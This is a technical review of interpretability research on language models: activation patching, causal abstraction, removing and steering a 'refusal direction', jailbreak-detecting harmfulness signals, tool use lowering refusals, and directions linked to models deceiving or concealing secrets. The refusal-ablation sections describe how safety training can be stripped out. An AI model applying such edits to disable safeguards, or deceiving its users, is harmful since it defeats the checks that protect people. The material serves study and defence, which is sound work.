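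Patching along the direction the researchers found closed 46.7 per cent of the gap between the model's scores for the two names. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the figure fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the MLP's whole activation widened the gap by 8 per cent. The MLP has many disconnected directions because it has 3,072 internal activations but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions. After the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the search found a direction with an even stronger effect.

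A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same checks. Patching along it shifted the gap by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the model's average preference. The shift was still 127.5 per cent after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the relevant later attention heads do not read. Patching the whole stream gave a shift of 123.6 per cent. The researchers also identified the heads that write to this direction, and found that it was close to the direction the later heads are most sensitive to (cosine 0.78). These results are much better evidence of a causal variable, because they do not rest only on the effect of a patch.

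### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They tested h3 in the tiny network by removing the direction's disconnected part. h3 carries the signal but still has such a part, because raising h3 by 2 while lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8, not 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

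This calculation keeps the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to unit length, the output is 5, so h3 passes. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because what remains of either direction is a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40 per cent of its effect and h3 keeps only 20 per cent. Neither version of the test can identify the genuine direction in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions instead of one.

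Wu and colleagues also argue more broadly that activations normally vary along some directions that don't affect later layers, so the geometry makes it unsurprising to find a disconnected component. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in the tiny network depend on the choice of coordinates, and that a rotation can make (1, 1, 0)/√2 the coordinate that carries the signal. But they argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

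The GPT-2 result is also weaker than the 46.7 per cent figure suggests. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that lowering the probability of a name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would close half the gap without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a signal is often spread over several components, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

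Wu and colleagues largely agree with Makelov and colleagues about what GPT-2 does. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues could switch the model's answer in about 70 per cent of cases by patching one direction in the residual stream, but in only 4 per cent by patching one in the MLP. The two groups disagree about what it means when a patch works through a normally inactive route. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure, whereas Makelov and colleagues think the patch creates a variable the model did not have. On either view, the direction can be used to control the model's behaviour, but this does not show that the model normally uses it.

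### Activations outside the normal range

The tiny network never produces the patched activation (3, 2, 1) by itself, since its normal activations all have the form (x, 0, x). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that such departures are common. Edits based on differences in means, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all moved activations away from their normal distribution. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs.

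One of their examples is a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. One of these units is inactive on all normal inputs. Adding the difference in means to two inputs from class B moves both into class A, but in one case only because the edit activates the normally inactive unit.

An edit can also cause a change that appears only later. In an extension of the example, the network chooses a further class, C, when a number supplied by the context is high enough. After the edit, it chooses C for any value above 0.75, whereas the unedited network would not choose C at 0.8. Tests that used only lower values would miss the change. Grant and colleagues note that nobody can check every context, so they recommend testing an edit in varied contexts and reporting how far it moves activations.

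Measuring distance from normal activations seems an obvious safeguard. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation that lies too far from the normal average, given how activations usually vary. It labels the departure harmful if the patch also has a sizeable effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests whether such distances can identify edits that work through hidden pathways.

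Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers did not change. They switched the pathways off after an edit to tell exactly which edits depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". On this task, the distance to the nearest normal activation had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying successful edits that used a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance. Those edits tended to be closer to normal activations than edits that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push through a planted pathway can change the answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The distance that *reward-lens* uses had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.82 across tasks and models.

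Automated searches readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of distributed alignment search's successes depended mainly on these pathways when they pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. On subject–verb agreement, the proportion ranged from under 1 per cent in some tests on GPT-2 to 76 per cent in one on Qwen2.5-7B.

Liu and Chen's own test repeats the edited run while holding neurons in the layers after the edit within the ranges they have on normal inputs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test was good at identifying edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their normal ranges (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00). It often failed when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

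Liu and Chen also applied their test to unmodified models, because planted pathways do not show how often the problem arises naturally. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard edits appeared to depend on abnormal activity, and at most 0.2 per cent of successful difference-in-means edits did. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that excluded the most obvious directions, where about 30 per cent of successful edits on subject–verb agreement appeared to depend on such activity.

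These results are reassuring about simple edits, but only for hidden pathways that take neurons outside their normal ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of these cases, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which only the combination of neuron values was abnormal. Liu and Chen add that a hidden pathway may not matter to someone who claims only that an edit is sufficient to control a behaviour.

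### Testing a whole algorithm

A single successful edit is consistent with many explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a more demanding standard. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, matches each intermediate variable to part of the network, and predicts the network's output when that part is given the value it has on a different input. This replacement is called an **interchange intervention**, and the proportion of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

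Suppose a network receives four objects and reports whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" have the same truth value. A proposed algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. If both pairs match in the original input, the correct output is "true". A researcher then replaces the supposed "first two match" variable with its value from another input. If the first pair differs in that other input, the output should become "false". If the first pair matches there but the last pair differs, the output should stay "true", even though the other input would normally give "false".

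An edit that only copied the other input's answer would fail the second test. Interchange interventions can therefore rule out many handles, because the algorithm predicts both when the output should change and when it should stay the same.

The standard depends, however, on how freely researchers may match variables to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with unrestricted mappings, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

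Roughly, if a layer's activation still identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output, and select an activation that produces that output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Experiments showed that this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues used flexible non-linear mappings to align an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task with Pythia language models. The alignment reached 100 per cent accuracy even in models with random weights, which could not do the task.

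But even when a perfect mapping exists, it may be hard to learn and may not work on new inputs. On the matching-pairs task, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy even with non-linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the mappings they trained. On the Mary-and-John task, mappings trained on one set of names failed on another. Testing on inputs that differ substantially from the training data can therefore expose some spurious fits.

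Restricting the mapping to linear functions also helps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task. This is some evidence that the linear test reflects the model's own computation, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that conclusion. The restriction also assumes that the network represents the variable linearly, which is not true of every feature.

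*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that the standard becomes trivial if mappings are unrestricted. It compares this to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements any program. It also says that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, so the linear restriction may exclude little in practice.

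Even under such limits, the match may not be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several mappings can connect the same network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions may not show where the network represents each variable. To locate the variable, researchers also need to trace which components write to a direction and which read from it, as Makelov and colleagues did in the residual stream of GPT-2.

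## What removing the refusal direction shows

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that largely controls whether the model refuses. They computed this direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests.

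Ablating the direction made the models largely stop refusing 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Passing these tests of necessity and sufficiency in so many models is strong evidence that the direction can be used to control refusal.

Ablation had little effect on general benchmarks, except for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of edit to seven models, most of them newer. TruthfulQA scores fell in all seven, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. They also found other refusal directions whose removal lowered the scores less. So at least part of the drop seems to come from removing something other than refusal that the difference-in-means direction also represents.

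In causal analysis, a variable mediates an effect if the effect passes through it. The phrase "mediated by a single direction" could mean only that editing this direction is enough to control refusal. It could also mean that no other direction would work, or that the direction is the model's representation of harm. Arditi and colleagues hypothesised that one feature, computed partway through the network, plays a key part in refusals of many different harmful requests. Such a feature would be a bottleneck for refusal, but it would not have to represent harm.

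### What another direction would have done

The usual control for an ablation, ablating a random direction, is weak. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, because 64 is the square root of 4,096, so ablating that direction removes very little. Activations often have much larger components along a difference in means, so ablating that direction could do more damage even if it had nothing to do with refusal.

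For a stricter, structure-matched control, researchers compute a difference in means in the same way, but between two sets of prompts that do not differ in the property of interest, such as two sets of harmless requests.

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) used both controls on a language model that accepts speech. They paired spoken harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. They measured the refusal margin, which is the model's score for starting its reply with words such as "I'm sorry" minus its score for words such as "Sure". Ablating the direction at one layer lowered the average margin on harmful requests from 6.85 to −0.25.

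| Direction ablated | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Harmful versus harmless requests written from templates | −7.10 |
| Harmful versus naturally worded harmless requests | −1.79 |
| Harmless versus harmless requests, largest of eight | 1.89 in size |
| Harmless versus harmless requests, average of eight | 0.47 in size |
| Random directions | at most 0.02 in size |

The main effect is more than 350 times the largest random effect, but less than four times the largest structure-matched one. Foo and Lee judged the structure-matched result ambiguous, using a rule they had set in advance.

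The second row of the table is a further reason for caution. The harmful requests were natural commands, while the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction may partly have reflected differences in phrasing. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect shrank by three quarters. This smaller figure may be an underestimate, because those requests came from a test set of harmless requests designed to look unsafe, and the model may already have leaned towards refusing some of them. Foo and Lee call the direction "refusal-linked" rather than specific to harm.

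The refusal margin is also an imperfect guide to what a model writes. In four audio models, ablation lowered the margin by similar amounts, between 5.6 and 7.7, but turned 75 per cent of refusals into harmful answers in one model, 49 per cent in another, 10 per cent in a third and none in the fourth. The last two had higher margins before ablation, which may partly explain the difference.

Some researchers check that ablating a random direction has any effect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of "derailed" responses, ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but the behaviour persisted. Ablating the fitted direction reduced derailed responses from 21 to 9 in the first run and from 23 to 5 in the second. The changes in wording show that the random edit had some effect, but not that the two edits were equally disruptive,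 because a tiny numerical change can alter one word and the rest of the response may then differ.

### A reading of zero may not mean "no refusal"

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, offer a way round the problem that zero may be a poor target for ablation. If refusal were a linear function of the activation, with no constant term, a reading of zero would mean no refusal. An affine function has a constant term, so "no refusal" can correspond to some other reading. They therefore move the reading to a reference value m, the average for harmless requests:

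h' = h − r(r·h) + m r

In the worked example from the first section, ablation moves the activation (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero. The affine edit moves the original activation to (1.64, 0.52), which has a reading of 1.4, the average when the property is absent.

The difference mattered most in a recurrent network, which processes text by updating a running state instead of using a transformer's attention. Plain ablation made this network produce strings of digits and word fragments, while the affine edit left its text coherent. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was too strong an intervention. A test that only counted refusals would have missed this failure, because it would have recorded the incoherent text as non-refusals.

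Marshall and colleagues also compared the affine edit with plain steering. With plain steering, Llama 3 8B's refusals still depended on how harmful the prompt was. The affine edit reduced this dependence but did not remove it. They suggest that the direction may be slightly wrong, or that removing one direction may not remove all the information about refusal.

### Other directions that control refusal

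Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to look for refusal directions. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and ablating it had to stop the model refusing harmful requests without changing its responses to harmless ones. They found cones of such directions in every model family they tested. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular directions with weights that are zero or positive. The largest had five dimensions, but the least effective directions sampled from a cone became weaker as its dimension grew, especially in smaller models.

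This rules out the idea that only one direction can control refusal, but it doesn't show that the models use five. Optimised searches can find directions that work through normally inactive pathways, as Makelov et al. and Liu and Chen showed for distributed alignment search. Wollschläger et al. also trained all their directions on the same target responses, which they acknowledge may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

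Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Ablating one leaves the reading along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers transform what remains non-linearly, which can change that reading. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the reading along the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that could each be ablated with almost no effect on the readings along the others at any layer. They found several, and ablating more of them together suppressed refusal further, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the directions being perpendicular.

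They also found that text alone could lower the reading along one of these independent directions. When they added text optimised to do this to harmful prompts, the model complied 36 per cent of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. But they had also optimised the text to produce compliance, so the lower reading may not have caused it.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt. Some asked for harmful content, while others were incomplete, required abilities the model lacks, or treated it as human. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 made the models refuse more. Steered this way, Gemma 2 9B refused 92 to 100 per cent of harmful requests and 93 to 100 per cent of harmless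 ones.

When a model refuses almost everything, refusal rates can differ little between directions. Joad and colleagues also found similar trade-offs at lower strengths, although the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The directions did change how the model refused. One led it to stress that it was not human, while others produced moral judgements or brief expressions of confusion.

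Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Joad and colleagues report that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests in categories unrelated to safety. However, ablating that direction turned only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals into answers on a pool of prompts from all the categories, depending on the model, which is surprisingly low if safety refusals had nearly disappeared. Both results show that removing one direction did not prevent every kind of refusal, even though one direction was enough to cause refusal.

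Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to a few. This could explain why different directions had similar effects. But a feature can be active in refusals without causing them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a feature associated with apologies was active in 97 per cent of refusals, but strengthening it never made the model open with an apology. A different feature controlled the opening word of the refusals. The autoencoder captured only about half the variation in the activations, so this breakdown is incomplete.

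### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The models refused most of the harmful requests and answered most of the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or both. A difference in means cannot separate two properties that vary together.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests had activations closer to those of other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests had activations closer to those of other harmless requests. At the end of the full prompt, after the tokens that the chat format adds, the activations were closer to those of other requests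 that got the same response, whether acceptance or refusal. Harmfulness therefore seemed to be encoded at the first position and refusal at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not tell the two directions apart by refusal rates. Instead, they appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, for the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Models normally answer "No" for a harmless request such as making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

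"No" is an awkward answer to use in this test, because models also use it to refuse. In an online discussion of the work, a reader asked whether the refusal direction was producing real refusals here. Zhao and colleagues replied that they had counted "No" answers, and that the direction may mainly promote words that express refusal. If so, an unchanged "No" doesn't prove that the model's judgement of harm stayed the same. The test with harmful requests is more informative. The model normally answered "Certainly" in that test, and adding the refusal direction pushed it towards "No". A direction that simply represented harm should have reinforced "Certainly".

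Distinguishing the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal can help detect jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal intact. On prompts that used persuasion to get Qwen2 to comply, a monitor that read the harmfulness signal classified 75 per cent correctly, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) instead describes jailbreaks as suppressing both signals, and proposes training that ties the two together.

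### The same request in a conversation and in a tool call

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight models responded to the same harmful requests when they replied in ordinary text and when they could carry out the requests by calling software tools. Refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower with tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 94 to 10 per cent. Making tools available often produced much of the drop, even when the model was told to reply in prose.

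The models still encoded whether a request was harmful. A direction fitted on conversations distinguished harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But the harm directions fitted on conversations and on tool requests had cosines of only 0.22 to 0.71. In seven models, silencing the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in one setting weakened that signal more than silencing the neurons selected in the other setting. The harm signal therefore seems to depend on partly different neurons in the two settings.

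At equal readings along a harm direction, the models refused less often when using tools than in conversation. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools change how a model turns its assessment of harm into a refusal, not the assessment itself. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that harm remains readable. The harm directions differ between the two settings, so equal readings may not reflect equal assessments of harm. They also measured compliance differently, using another model to judge conversations and an automatic check for tool calls.

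One of their results seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' findings. Where they could estimate both a harm direction and a refusal direction, the two were closely aligned, with a similarity of 76 to 97 per cent of the maximum the data allowed. But they measured both directions just before the first word of the reply, while Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness earlier, at the end of the user's request. By the later position, a model may already have turned its assessment of harm into a decision to refuse.

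An edit's success in conversation is weak evidence about its effect on tool use. When Rodríguez and colleagues partially ablated refusal directions, refusals of tool requests disappeared at lower ablation strengths than refusals in conversation did. They treat this result as only suggestive, because a direction may capture refusal better in one setting than in the other.

### Why a coarse edit is enough

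An edit based on so little knowledge can work because many causes of refusal may act through a single internal quantity. Suppose separate mechanisms detect violence, fraud and other harms, all of them increase a quantity s, and the model refuses when s rises above a threshold. Someone who keeps s low can stop all these refusals without knowing how any of the detectors work.

The ablated direction doesn't have to match s exactly, either. Suppose a harmful request moves the activation by 10 units along s, and the ablated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with s. The edit removes 0.8² = 64 per cent of the signal, leaving 3.6 units. If the threshold for refusing is 5, the model stops refusing even though more than a third of the signal remains. The part of the ablated direction that does not match s may cause side effects, which a test that only counts refusals would not detect.

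Suppressing refusal also relies on an ability the model already has, since most of its training has prepared it to answer requests. The edit only has to stop the model from refusing, without specifying what it should answer.

Several directions can each control refusal even if it passes through a bottleneck. Recognising harm, deciding to refuse and choosing the opening words could be successive steps, and an edit at any of them might stop the refusal. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that two nearly perpendicular directions could both cause refusals. But the bottleneck is not perfect. Joad and colleagues mention work by Prakash and colleagues that found "hydra" features for refusal, which stay dormant until earlier features are suppressed. If such backups are strong enough, blocking the main route will not stop the refusal.

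### Behaviours with several routes

A model can deceive by inventing a fact, leaving one out or describing true facts misleadingly. If these do not all depend on a common step, an edit that blocks one may leave the others. Suppose three independent routes each lead to deception in 30 per cent of cases. The model then deceives in 66 per cent of cases, and completely blocking one route reduces this only to 51 per cent. The reduction would be smaller if the model switched to another route whenever one was blocked.

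*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) measured invention and omission separately, using another model to score the deception in each response. Without edits, the average score was 6.2 for invention and 49.7 for omission. The researchers subtracted four deception directions at several strengths. At the lowest strength, all four cut invention to between 1.0 and 2.3, below the range of 4.5 to 7.0 for random directions. Omission fell only to between 25.6 and 37.4.

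Stronger edits did not reliably reduce deception. At the highest strength, one direction reduced omission to 14.2, but another, which had reduced both omission and invention at low strength, raised them to 75.4 and 35.8. This second direction also made the responses less coherent, so part of the increase may reflect damaged text. The reversal would still be a serious problem for anyone using the direction as a safeguard.

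*Rift* (2026) found a direction that distinguished lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding the direction did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it from deceptive runs did not restore the truth in any of eight cases. Eight cases in one small model are too few to show that deception cannot be steered, but the result suggests that deception differs from refusal. To be honest, a model must produce the correct answer as well as stop lying.

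*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) identified 112 features, each of which could switch a model between revealing and concealing a secret when its strength was changed. Deception may work through many separate mechanisms, or the features might all feed into one bottleneck. The edits were also large, changing each feature by five times its original activation, so some may have switched the response by disrupting the model rather than by acting on deception.

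Refusals vary widely in reason and style but seem to share a large common component, so different kinds of deception might share one too. Researchers could check by fitting a direction to one kind of deception and testing its effect on the others. Success would be harder to measure than it was for refusal, which is usually visible in the reply, because detecting a lie requires knowing what is true and what evidence the model had.

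## Side effects of activation steering

An edit is specific if it changes the intended behaviour and leaves other behaviours alone. Specificity is the behavioural counterpart of the selectivity that Canby and colleagues measured with probes. An edit that does nothing scores perfectly on both measures, so a claim of specificity means little without the size of the intended effect.

Steering can cause side effects in two ways. The vector may change something besides its target, like the flattery direction that also encoded response length. Or it may change only the target variable, but other behaviours may depend on that variable. A model steered towards short answers will give fewer examples, however precise the edit, because examples take up space. Only the first kind shows a lack of causal precision, but both matter when deciding whether to use the edit.

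Several groups developed the current methods of steering language models in 2023, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes how those methods differ. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for another, Panickssery and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs, and Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of attention heads. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that the effect of a steering vector varies widely between inputs, so a vector can work well on average but do little on some inputs. Researchers usually looked for side effects only after steering, and only on a few hand-picked measures.

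### Sixty-seven behaviours at once

Ong and colleagues steered three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) towards each of 67 behaviours and measured the effect on all 67. The behaviours include asking for clarification, using analogies, adding security checks to code, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they computed a difference in means over about 50 pairs of prompts and added the resulting direction at every token position in one middle layer.

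Some behaviours appear only in response to certain prompts, so the researchers used 96 prompts from six groups, including ambiguous requests, coding problems and upset customers. For each direction, they found the widest range of steering strengths that left the text coherent, and sampled four responses at each of five strengths within that range. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response for every behaviour, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

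For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j against the strength of steering towards behaviour i. The average slope across the prompts is M_ij, one entry in the **cross-effect matrix**. Each row of the matrix holds the effects of steering one behaviour, and each column holds the effects on one behaviour. Because some directions tolerate stronger steering than others, Ong and colleagues multiply each slope by the width w_i of the range of strengths:

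Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

If the score for giving examples rises by 5 points per unit of steering strength, and strength ranges from −0.04 to 0.04, then Δ is 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points. A full matrix requires about 128,000 responses per model.

Steering reliably moved the target behaviour in the intended direction for 52 of the behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. For these, the researchers tested each side effect for a difference from zero, correcting for the thousands of tests. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a significant effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were far larger. For example, Gemma-3-4B's score for initiative rose by 1.09 points when the model was steered towards explaining its policies clearly. The experiment could not reliably detect effects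 smaller than about 0.1 points, so the true share of affected pairs may be higher.

Steering along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the scoring process is unlikely to have created the effects. However, this control was small, and random directions are weak controls for both steering and ablation.

About 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern, in which steering tended to make a model either terser or more expansive, with more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching. Much of this may be the second kind of side effect, since an expansive answer can include many things. But changes in response length explained at most 19 per cent of the variation, and about half of the significant effects changed little when the researchers removed the main pattern.

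All these results depend on a language model's scores. A second judge model from another family ranked responses very similarly (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge met the researchers' own standard for only four behaviours. The general finding that side effects are common seems more reliable than any particular entry in the matrix.

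### Effects that differ in each direction

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects in opposite directions like these. Of 182 such pairs, 174 passed a stricter test that required both effects to hold up.

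A small example shows how steering one behaviour can change another. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and steering uses the vectors v_A = (1, 0) for behaviour A and v_B = (0.6, 0.8) for behaviour B. The later layers produce each behaviour from a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights (1, 0.5) for A and (−0.5, 1) for B. A steering vector changes a behaviour by its dot product with that behaviour's weights. Steering with v_A changes B by 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, and steering with v_B changes A by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = +1.0.

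| Steering vector | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| v_A = (1, 0) | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| v_B = (0.6, 0.8) | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to v_B | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| (0.89, 0.45), along A's readout | +1.12 | 0 |

Each vector increases its own behaviour, so both would pass an ordinary test of steering. Their cosine similarity is 0.6 in either order, so it cannot predict both side effects, −0.5 and +1.0. The last row shows an edit that changes A without affecting B, but finding it requires knowing how the later layers use the activation.

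In the three real models, the cosine between steering vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23 per cent, but the best version differed between models, so choosing it required measuring the side effects it was meant to predict. Part of the problem is that cosine is symmetric, while the effects of steering two behaviours on each other can have opposite signs. This happened in 26 per cent of pairs, but a symmetric measure can still get one of the two signs right in each such pair, so it could predict 87 per cent of all signs. A more basic problem is that a difference in means describes where activations lie when a behaviour is present, which need not match how later layers respond when the vector is added.

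A common safety precaution is to check that a new steering vector has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction. If this worked, vectors more similar to the refusal direction would raise refusal more. Ong and colleagues found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 between similarity and the measured effect on refusal. The confidence intervals all included zero, but none extended above +0.19. Low similarity to the refusal direction therefore doesn't show that steering is safe. If B in the table were refusal, the third vector would change refusal twice as much as the refusal vector does, despite having a cosine of zero with it. The study measured refusal on borderline requests, not resistance to deliberate jailbreaks.

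### Forecasts from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering at all. From one to two thousand ordinary responses per model, they learned a linear map W that predicts activations a few layers after the steering layer from activations at that layer. They also trained a probe r_j for each behaviour at the later layer. Their forecast for the effect of steering i on behaviour j is

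r_j · (W v_i)

The map propagates the steering vector v_i through the network, and the probe r_j measures the result. Because v_i and r_j play different roles, the forecast effect of steering i on j can differ from that of steering j on i.

Among the tenth of pairs with the largest forecasts, the new method predicted the sign correctly for 68, 78 and 71 per cent in the three models, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. The behaviour in question was always held out. Plain cosine similarity was right for 66, 75 and 67 per cent, and the differences between the two methods could easily be due to chance. The new method was better at ranking the side effects of an unfamiliar steering vector, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also covers behaviours for which no working steering vector exists.

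The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected, since some behaviours shift under almost any steering. A list of those sensitive behaviours identified the largest effects better than the forecast, which flagged only about a fifth of them but gave the right sign for at least 90 per cent of those it flagged.

Most of the error came from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and applied the probes to the actual change in activations, the rankings improved little. When they fitted new readouts to the measured effects of other steering vectors, the rank correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contained much of the information needed to predict the side effects, but probes trained on ordinary text combined the coordinates wrongly. The tests of probes as guides to editing showed the same difference between reading a property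 and causing it.

### Steering compared with asking

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues asked whether steering is worth its side effects when a user could simply put a request in the prompt. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on 15 measures. Nineteen methods edit activations, and the other four use prompts or further training. The researchers applied them to the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models to make responses express chosen concepts. A judge model scored the expression of each concept from 0 to 2. Other tests covered fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness, and refusals.

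Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering, so comparing methods at one strength each could make a weak method appear to have few side effects. Yang and colleagues instead varied the strength and plotted the average of eleven kinds of degradation against how well the output expressed the concept. Some activation methods expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model, but all of those also caused more degradation on average. One of the strongest methods learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it at each token. In the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points and caused an average degradation of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Methods that take a direction straight from the activations, such as difference in means, generally had worse trade-offs than methods trained on examples of the desired output.

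Weak steering sometimes improved measures it was not meant to affect, which is a failure of specificity even if the improvement is welcome. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, which suggests that a small disturbance alone does not explain them. The researchers conclude that the steered concepts overlap with the abilities being tested.

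The side effects also grew on unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, difference-in-means steering raised the concept score by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages, so checking only the concept score would have missed the increase in side effects. The damage to the responses' relevance rose from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the damage to their fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58.

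The ranking of prompting over steering may not hold everywhere. The study covers two models of one family and edits at a single layer for most methods, and an average of eleven measures depends on how each is weighted. Models are also good at following an instruction to bring up a concept, but they may respond very differently to an instruction to believe something, such as that nobody is testing them.

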